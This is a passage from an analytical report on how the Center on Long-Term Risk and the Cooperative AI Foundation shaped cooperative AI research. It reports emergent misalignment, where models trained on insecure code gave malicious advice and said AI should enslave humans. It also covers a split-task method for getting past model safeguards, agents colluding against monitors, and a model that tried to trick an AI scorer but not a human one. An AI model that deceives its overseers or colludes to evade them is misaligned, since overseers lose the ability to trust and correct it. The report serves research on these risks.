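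The experiment matters because competing companies train their systems separately. An algorithm may look cooperative in every test its developer runs but fail to cooperate with a system that another company trained.

Game theorists had long studied how players choose among several equilibria, but research on learning agents had concentrated on dilemmas with one obvious cooperative outcome. CLR's researchers helped bring the harder case into machine learning. Two NeurIPS workshops accepted the paper, which is a modest start, but of the five ideas this one probably came closest to joining mainstream cooperative AI research. Other researchers would likely have run into the problem once agents from different companies began to deal with each other.

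### Spite

All these methods depend on the agents wanting to avoid a needless disaster. A spiteful agent, which values harm to others for its own sake, may not want to. CLR's researchers looked at why evolution sometimes favours spite in animals and people. Harming others can punish them, show a willingness to accept losses, weaken a rival, or help one's own group against another. Some ways of training AI systems might have similar effects. For example, if a developer keeps only the better-performing half of a group of competing agents, an agent can survive by hurting the others instead of improving.

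The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 grant to CLR funded Mia Taylor to study whether a model trained on data with more spiteful behaviour is more likely to become spiteful when it later learns by trial and error.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has since moved somewhat away from conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* covers spitefulness, sadism and a taste for punishment, and includes motives for causing suffering that are unrelated to conflict. A persona is a bundle of traits that tend to appear together in a language model. CLR hopes developers can prevent malicious personas from forming.

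This has led to the most prominent research CLR's people have worked on. A team trained models to write insecure code, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, in some cases up to half the time. They gave malicious advice, and some said AI should enslave humans. The team published the result in *Nature* in 2026. The paper's nine authors include Niels Warncke of CLR and two people who have held CLR fellowships, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*.

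CLR's researchers also worked on a remedy, inoculation prompting, in which the training examples ask for the unwanted trait. In one test, a model was trained on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without that instruction, it still used capitals but answered in English.

Others were interested in personas for their own reasons. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, that language models learn to simulate many characters and that later training selects one. Someone would therefore have studied personas without CLR, though perhaps with less attention to sadism and spite. Most of this work is about the character of a single model, so it is weak evidence about whether CLR changed the direction of cooperative AI.

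### How the ideas reached universities

The ideas spread mainly because researchers moved between institutions. Oesterheld worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) from 2016 to 2018, according to its *Team* page. By 2021 he was at Duke University with Conitzer, and CLR's grant fund gave him a scholarship for his graduate studies that year. He is now assistant director of Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and still mentors CLR's summer fellows. Emery Cooper, formerly one of CLR's lead researchers, also moved to the laboratory.

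Nathaniel Sauerberg took a similar route. He was a CLR summer fellow in 2022 and later visited Conitzer's laboratory, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a seminar he gave in March 2026. He is now a doctoral student at the University of Texas.

Conitzer is the most important convert to this research. He had never worked for CLR, but he has helped write much of the theory. The Swiss funder's grant to his laboratory strengthened an existing connection. Conitzer had other interests, and he might not have taken up surrogate goals if a student who had helped invent them had not joined his department.

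### Who else took the ideas up?

Safe Pareto improvements have received very little independent follow-up in the decade since Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld list four earlier papers on the subject. Of the six people who wrote them, five have worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) or held a fellowship there, and the sixth is Conitzer. In 2026 CLR estimated that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers were working on the subject in total.

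There is little sign that AI companies use surrogate goals either. OpenAI gave Oesterheld and colleagues credits for their experiments and Anthropic gave them free access to its models, but supporting experiments doesn't mean the companies are building surrogate goals into their products. In 2026, CLR was still planning its pitch to the companies, and it meant to ask them not to rule out safe Pareto improvements, rather than to adopt them.

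CLR's secrecy explains part of this. In its 2022 review, CLR acknowledged that it had not shared a significant majority of its main research group's work from that year with the intended readers. A series of posts it did publish, on when technical work could reduce conflict between AI systems, "didn't get much engagement", although some outside researchers had liked the drafts.

CLR may have influenced individual researchers privately, since it showed some of them internal documents. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, discussed surrogate goals on the 80,000 Hours podcast and later contributed to DiGiovanni's agenda. But outsiders cannot check what happened in private conversations, and a group that keeps most of its work private has a weaker claim to have changed what other people study.

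It may be too soon to judge. Safe Pareto improvements require agents that can make commitments others can verify, and hardly anyone had such agents in 2021. Tennenholtz also described his programs many years before there were AI systems that might use them. CLR's broader concerns did reach at least one large funder, since Schmidt Sciences based its 2026 call partly on Clifton's agenda.

On present evidence, suffering-focused researchers added a few questions that the field would otherwise have lacked, above all how to make threats harmless without deciding who should win, but they have not yet persuaded many others to work on these questions. To test this judgement, one could list the papers that cite these ideas, leaving out those by anyone who has worked at CLR or in Conitzer's laboratory, or taken money from CLR or the Swiss funder.

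## Whether the money made the field more concerned with safety

The Swiss money made the field more concerned with safety if it led people to study risks when they would otherwise have studied only how well AI agents perform. Whether their research makes conflict less likely is a separate question.

The foundation could make the field more concerned with safety through its choice of grants and its publications, and the funder could do so through its seat on the foundation's board.

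### What the foundation looks for

The Cooperative AI Foundation judges research areas by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. An area is important if it is likely to make advanced AI more cooperative "for the benefit of all", regardless of its standing in the researcher's own discipline. To judge neglectedness, the foundation asks, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" An area is tractable if researchers can expect to make progress in it.

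None of these criteria is specifically about safety. An AI system that helps millions of voters find a compromise could meet all of them. The foundation addresses safety through differential progress, meaning it wants research that does more for cooperation than for deception, manipulation or coercion. Its example is the ability to commit, which an agent can use to honour agreements or to make threats.

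The example of two farms on one aquifer shows how close these uses are. If B's system can bind itself to hold back exactly when A's does, both farms earn 3. But B's system could also bind itself to pump fully unless A holds back and pays B 1.9. A would keep 1.1 by agreeing and get at most 1 by refusing, so A agrees and B ends up with 4.9. A funder who wants differential progress therefore has to find research that makes agreements easier to keep but doesn't also make threats more credible.

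This criterion has a fairly clear link to CLR. For details, the foundation refers readers to a seminar, evidently the one on the "motivation and measurement" of differential progress that Jesse Clifton gave with Sammy Martin in March 2022. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022), Clifton was working for both the foundation and CLR at the time, and Martin had done research with CLR's support. Others shared the underlying worry. Dafoe and colleagues had warned in 2020 that better cooperative abilities might also improve coercive ones, but CLR's people seem to have helped turn that warning into a criterion a grantmaker could apply.

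### Did the grants follow the criteria?

The early grants fit the criteria only loosely. Most of the first twelve went to groups that had already published on similar topics, which makes it doubtful that the work was neglected. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions deception, coercion or catastrophic failure in its summaries of only two of these grants, those for the laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and the project on negotiation by language models.

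Some of the other work could be used for good or harm. The Oxford group and Akbir Khan studied agents that influence how other agents learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a LOLA agent did better than the naive learner it was shaping, so the method can favour whoever uses it. The foundation describes only the helpful use, in which agents guide each other towards better outcomes. Its reviewers may have discussed the harmful use, and their reports on the winning proposals would show whether they did.

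The Cooperative AI Foundation deliberately made its 2024 call for proposals as inclusive as it could. *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* reports that a large majority of the proposals were out of scope and that many of the rest did not match the foundation's priorities. This supports the worry that broad wording dilutes the original purpose, since researchers who hear that a funder wants "cooperation" will reasonably submit whatever they already do under that heading.

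The foundation then narrowed the call to eight research areas, including collusion and multi-agent security, according to Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*. Applicants had to choose at least one. The top two priorities were to understand and evaluate what agents can do that affects cooperation, and what they tend to do.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* also says that the most important failures occur between agents with different objectives, so research on agents that share a goal was much less likely to win money. It gives coordination between self-driving cars as an example of too narrow an application. Cars sharing a road had been a typical case in the 2020 agenda by Dafoe and colleagues.

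Control over the grants changed too. In 2024, outside researchers on a committee made the final recommendations to the trustees. From 2025, the foundation's own staff made them, with the outside researchers as advisers. The staff had more time for the work and were more accountable for the results.

A larger share of the next grant money went to research on dangers. Of the five grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation listed in July 2025, three were on coercion, spite and international security. These three all began that year and received about a third of the money, compared with about a sixth for work mainly about catastrophic failure in the first twelve grants. The other two dated from 2024. The sample is small, and the list left out four other grants from 2025.

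The project on coercion, led by Sophia Hatz, most closely matches the foundation's idea of differential progress. Hatz is looking for practical ways to measure abilities that make agents better at coercion, some of which also make their promises more believable. Without such measures, a grantmaker can only guess whether a project does more for agreements or for threats. The foundation had been using differential progress as a criterion for about three years by then, which suggests that applying it was harder than adopting it.

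The foundation came to select for safety, but only gradually. The change came just as companies were putting language-model agents on the market, so a funder with no connection to CLR might have made it too.

### A report on what can go wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published in February 2025, was the foundation's most visible attempt to set an agenda. It describes how groups of AI agents can do harm even if each agent would be safe alone, and it classifies failures by the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Its 44 authors came from universities, AI companies and safety organisations.

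| Failure | What happens | An example |
|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | Agents with the same goal fail to act together | Two driving models, one trained on American rules and one on Indian rules, blocked an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training did so in 2 of 40. |
| **Conflict** | Agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | In tests of 15 language models with shared resources such as fish stocks, even the best kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. |
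| **Collusion** | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Pricing algorithms in Germany's retail petrol market |

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: agents know things that others do not, or deceive each other.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole group.
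- Selection pressures: training or competition rewards harmful behaviour.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to each other create feedback loops, as in the flash crash of 2010.
- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises, or they bind themselves to threats.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers use many agents together, or exploit the connections between them.

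One experiment they cite shows why testing each agent alone may not be enough. When the experimenters tried to get vulnerable computer code from a strong model with strict safeguards and a weak model with few safeguards, each produced it less than 3 per cent of the time. When they gave the difficult but harmless parts of the task to the strong model and the harmful parts to the weak one, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

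Hammond and colleagues recommend testing agents together, creating secure protocols for interactions between agents, and developing methods that let agents reward each other for cooperating. For questions such as who is liable when no single system caused the harm, they recommend drawing on law, financial regulation and other fields that already deal with complex groups.

### What changed after 2020

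Dafoe and colleagues organised their 2020 agenda around abilities that help agents cooperate, and dealt with possible harms in one section. Hammond and colleagues organise their 2025 agenda around failures, and admit that they almost entirely leave out the benefits of having many agents. Collusion is one of their three main failures, and they name it as one of their departures from earlier agendas. Dafoe and colleagues had discussed collusion, including the danger that pricing algorithms would learn it without communicating, but only as a side effect of progress.

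The Cooperative AI Foundation's description of its mission changed in the same direction. In 2021 its mission was to improve the cooperative intelligence of AI. In its 2024 strategy, the foundation explained that it now spoke of wanting to "control" cooperation rather than "encourage" it, because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, it described its mission as making sure that people can understand and control how far AI systems cooperate.

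People from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) played a large part in the 2025 report. Of the seven people who led or organised it, Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and Euan McLean appear on CLR's list of former research fellows, and Clifton worked there. Clifton also co-led the section on conflict, while Caspar Oesterheld and Vojtěch Kovařík, who had both spent time at CLR, led the one on commitment and trust. Both sections cover extortion, which CLR's researchers had long cared about and most others had not studied.

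But Clifton worked on the conflict section with Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who had both helped write the 2020 agenda. Researchers with no obvious link to CLR led the sections on networks, unstable dynamics and security. Without CLR, a report on multi-agent risks would probably have covered most of the same topics, with less about extortion and about commitments that go wrong.

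### Did anyone change what they study?

The author list is some of the best evidence that the foundation drew ordinary multi-agent researchers towards risk. Seven of the 17 people named on its first twelve grants became co-authors, and five of those seven led a section. Wolfram Barfuss, for example, had a grant to study how large groups learn to cooperate, and led the section on how groups of agents become unstable. Michael Wellman had a grant to measure cooperation, and led the section on private information. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of dilution, because a narrower funder might never have met these people.

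Still, a researcher can write a section of a report in a few weeks and then go back to other work. Christian Schroeder de Witt is a more convincing case. The foundation's early grant let him join Foerster's group at Oxford, which works on machine learning with several agents. By 2025 he was leading the report's section on security and had published on how AI agents might send each other hidden messages. But he also thanks five other sources of support, including British public funders and OpenAI, so other organisations were also willing to pay for such work.

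A better test would compare papers by funded and unfunded researchers, and could include the doctoral fellows. One fellow in the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 cohort is studying how agents coordinate covertly inside their neural networks, and another is building decoy agents to detect collusion. Both evidently study risk, but they may have chosen their subjects before they applied for the fellowship.

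### Who has used the report

Schmidt Sciences and its partners named the report as one of three inspirations for their joint funding call in June 2026. Researchers at or supported by AI companies have also cited it.

Its effect on governments is harder to trace. The project followed discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, so some officials were interested before it had published anything. The idea may have come from them or from the foundation. The foundation has since hired its first chief executive from the institute. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, who had worked on strategy at the institute for two years, would lead the foundation from October 2026.

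According to Tilli, the foundation argued in Brussels for including multi-agent risks in the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. It did this in 2024, before it published the report. This does not show that the foundation got the change it wanted. To assess its influence, one could compare drafts of the code from before and after its submission, and look for citations of the report in national and international assessments of AI safety.

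Other safety researchers already had many of the same concerns. Critch and Krueger wrote about them in 2020 because they feared extinction, and Hammond and colleagues say the work most similar to theirs is a 2019 paper by Manheim on how several AI systems can fail together. The foundation's contribution was to bring 44 people together to write about the subject at length, which took organisation and money.

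### Who runs the foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees in 2021, but its website now lists only two of them, Allan Dafoe and Gillian Hadfield. The other current trustees it lists are Clifton, Thore Graepel and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. The Charity Commission's *Trustees COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists Horvitz instead of Graepel. It is probably out of date, because trustees have to update the register themselves and Graepel joined in October 2025.

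The funder held one of the five trustee seats at the start, through its president, Donnelly, and holds one now, through Clifton. Clifton helps decide how the foundation spends its money and is also a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, which supplied most of that money. Such arrangements are common among charities with one large donor. They keep the donor well informed, but can also make other trustees reluctant to disagree.

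The funder probably has more influence through the foundation's dependence on its money than through its seat, since one vote cannot carry a decision. According to the 2026 job advertisement, the new chief executive was to build "a diversified funding base", which would reduce that dependence. If the foundation succeeds, its later choices will give a better idea of how much of its concern with safety came from the Swiss funder.

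The change from Donnelly to Clifton may matter more for expertise. Donnelly came from finance and operations, while Clifton wrote CLR's research agenda and can judge proposals on bargaining. The board therefore knows more about the funder's original concerns than it did in 2021, even though the number of seats is the same.

Mainstream researchers are nevertheless in the majority. The foundation's seven advisers are Leibo, Hughes, Kate Larson, Jakob Foerster, Natasha Jaques, Vincent Conitzer and Noam Brown of OpenAI. Five of the eight people who wrote the 2020 agenda are now trustees or advisers. Foerster, Jaques and Conitzer have also received grants. The foundation's rules allow this and give outside reviewers an important role in assessing such applications, but a fairly small group of people still both advises on the field and receives money to work in it.

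### Why suffering is hard to find in the documents

The foundation's public pages show very few signs of its funder's ethics. One possible reason is the two sets of communication guidelines that CLR worked on in 2019 with Nick Beckstead of the Open Philanthropy Project.

In his guidelines, Beckstead asked other longtermists to give more prominence to beliefs and priorities that matter to people concerned about s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) used its guidelines to ask its own side to write about pessimistic views of the future with more nuance. It asked writers to consider stressing moral uncertainty and cooperation between people with different values, to concentrate on practical questions where possible, and to anticipate misunderstandings. CLR wanted to make sure that anyone its writings persuaded would also share its commitment against violence.

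Nothing in this account suggests a plan to hide s-risks, and Beckstead's guidelines were meant to make them more visible. But an author who follows CLR's advice to focus on practical questions may well write about failed bargaining without saying why it matters so much. The guidelines were also hard to find. CLR sent its guidelines to the most active authors, and later admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full text sooner.

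A simpler explanation for the foundation's silence is that its trustees and grantees disagree about ethics, and nobody needs a view on suffering to work on AI conflict. Either way, counting uses of the word "suffering" is a poor way to measure the funder's influence. A better way is to look for subjects that suffering-focused researchers cared about unusually early, such as extortion and spite. Both appear in the foundation's grants from 2025, and its report clearly covers extortion.

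### Is it really capability research?

A critic can object that cooperative AI research mostly makes AI more capable without necessarily making it safer. Three of the four abilities that Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI systems to have are understanding others, communicating well and making believable commitments, all of which are also useful for blackmail. The research could even undermine other safety work, because many plans for controlling advanced AI use one system to watch another and fail if the two collude.

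*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a way to examine this objection. It provides a questionnaire for judging whether a project improves safety more than it improves AI in general. The questions include whether general cognitive ability already predicts the skill being studied, and whether the safety gain is only a by-product of better AI. One project that does well on these questions trains image classifiers to resist deliberately misleading pictures. The training makes the classifiers more expensive and less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it is plainly not a general improvement. The paper accepts cooperative AI as an area of safety research, provided it does not advance general capabilities as a side effect.

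Research on miscoordination does rather badly by this standard. Hammond and colleagues expect agents with a shared goal to coordinate better as they become better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, and companies want those abilities anyway. More capable agents may, however, be more prone to conflict and collusion. The foundation's later preference for research on agents with different objectives is therefore a move towards safety, and its earlier grants are more open to the objection.

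Some work in the field, such as one experiment for the 2025 report, exposes weaknesses in AI oversight but does little to improve AI. Researchers trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned phrases for tricking language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to trick the scorer about 4 per cent of the time when told that another model would do the scoring, but never when told that a person would.

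Defenders of cooperative AI also reply that companies are already developing these abilities, so the field adds little to the danger and can concentrate on directing them. This is plausible, but if the abilities are coming anyway, grants to improve them fail the foundation's own test of neglectedness. The reply is a good defense of research on how to measure, restrain or redirect the abilities, but a much weaker defense of research that simply strengthens them.

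### Is alignment enough?

Another objection is that alignment research makes the field redundant, because a capable system that really serves its owner should be able to negotiate good deals for them. Hammond and colleagues answer that well-aligned agents can still cause disaster together, even if their goals are very similar. Greater capability does not remove the problem either, since an owner may gain a lot from an agent that is good at exploiting others.

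They concede to the critics that better agents can do less to help if their owners are bitterly opposed. They also concede that if one system serves everybody, cooperation becomes the problem of aligning that system with several people at once, and the foundation has funded work on that too. But rival companies and hostile states are unlikely to hand their decisions to the same system.

Developers could instead train every system to be considerate, as they already train chatbots to be polite, but a little consideration would not be enough. Suppose each of the two farms' systems values the other farm's earnings at a fifth of its own. If the other farm holds back, pumping is worth 5 and holding back is worth 3.6. If the other farm pumps, pumping is worth 1.2 and holding back is worth 1. Both systems still pump, and each farm still earns 1. Holding back becomes the better choice in every case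 only when each system values the other farm's earnings at more than two-thirds of its own, and few farmers would buy a system that gave their neighbours' earnings so much weight.
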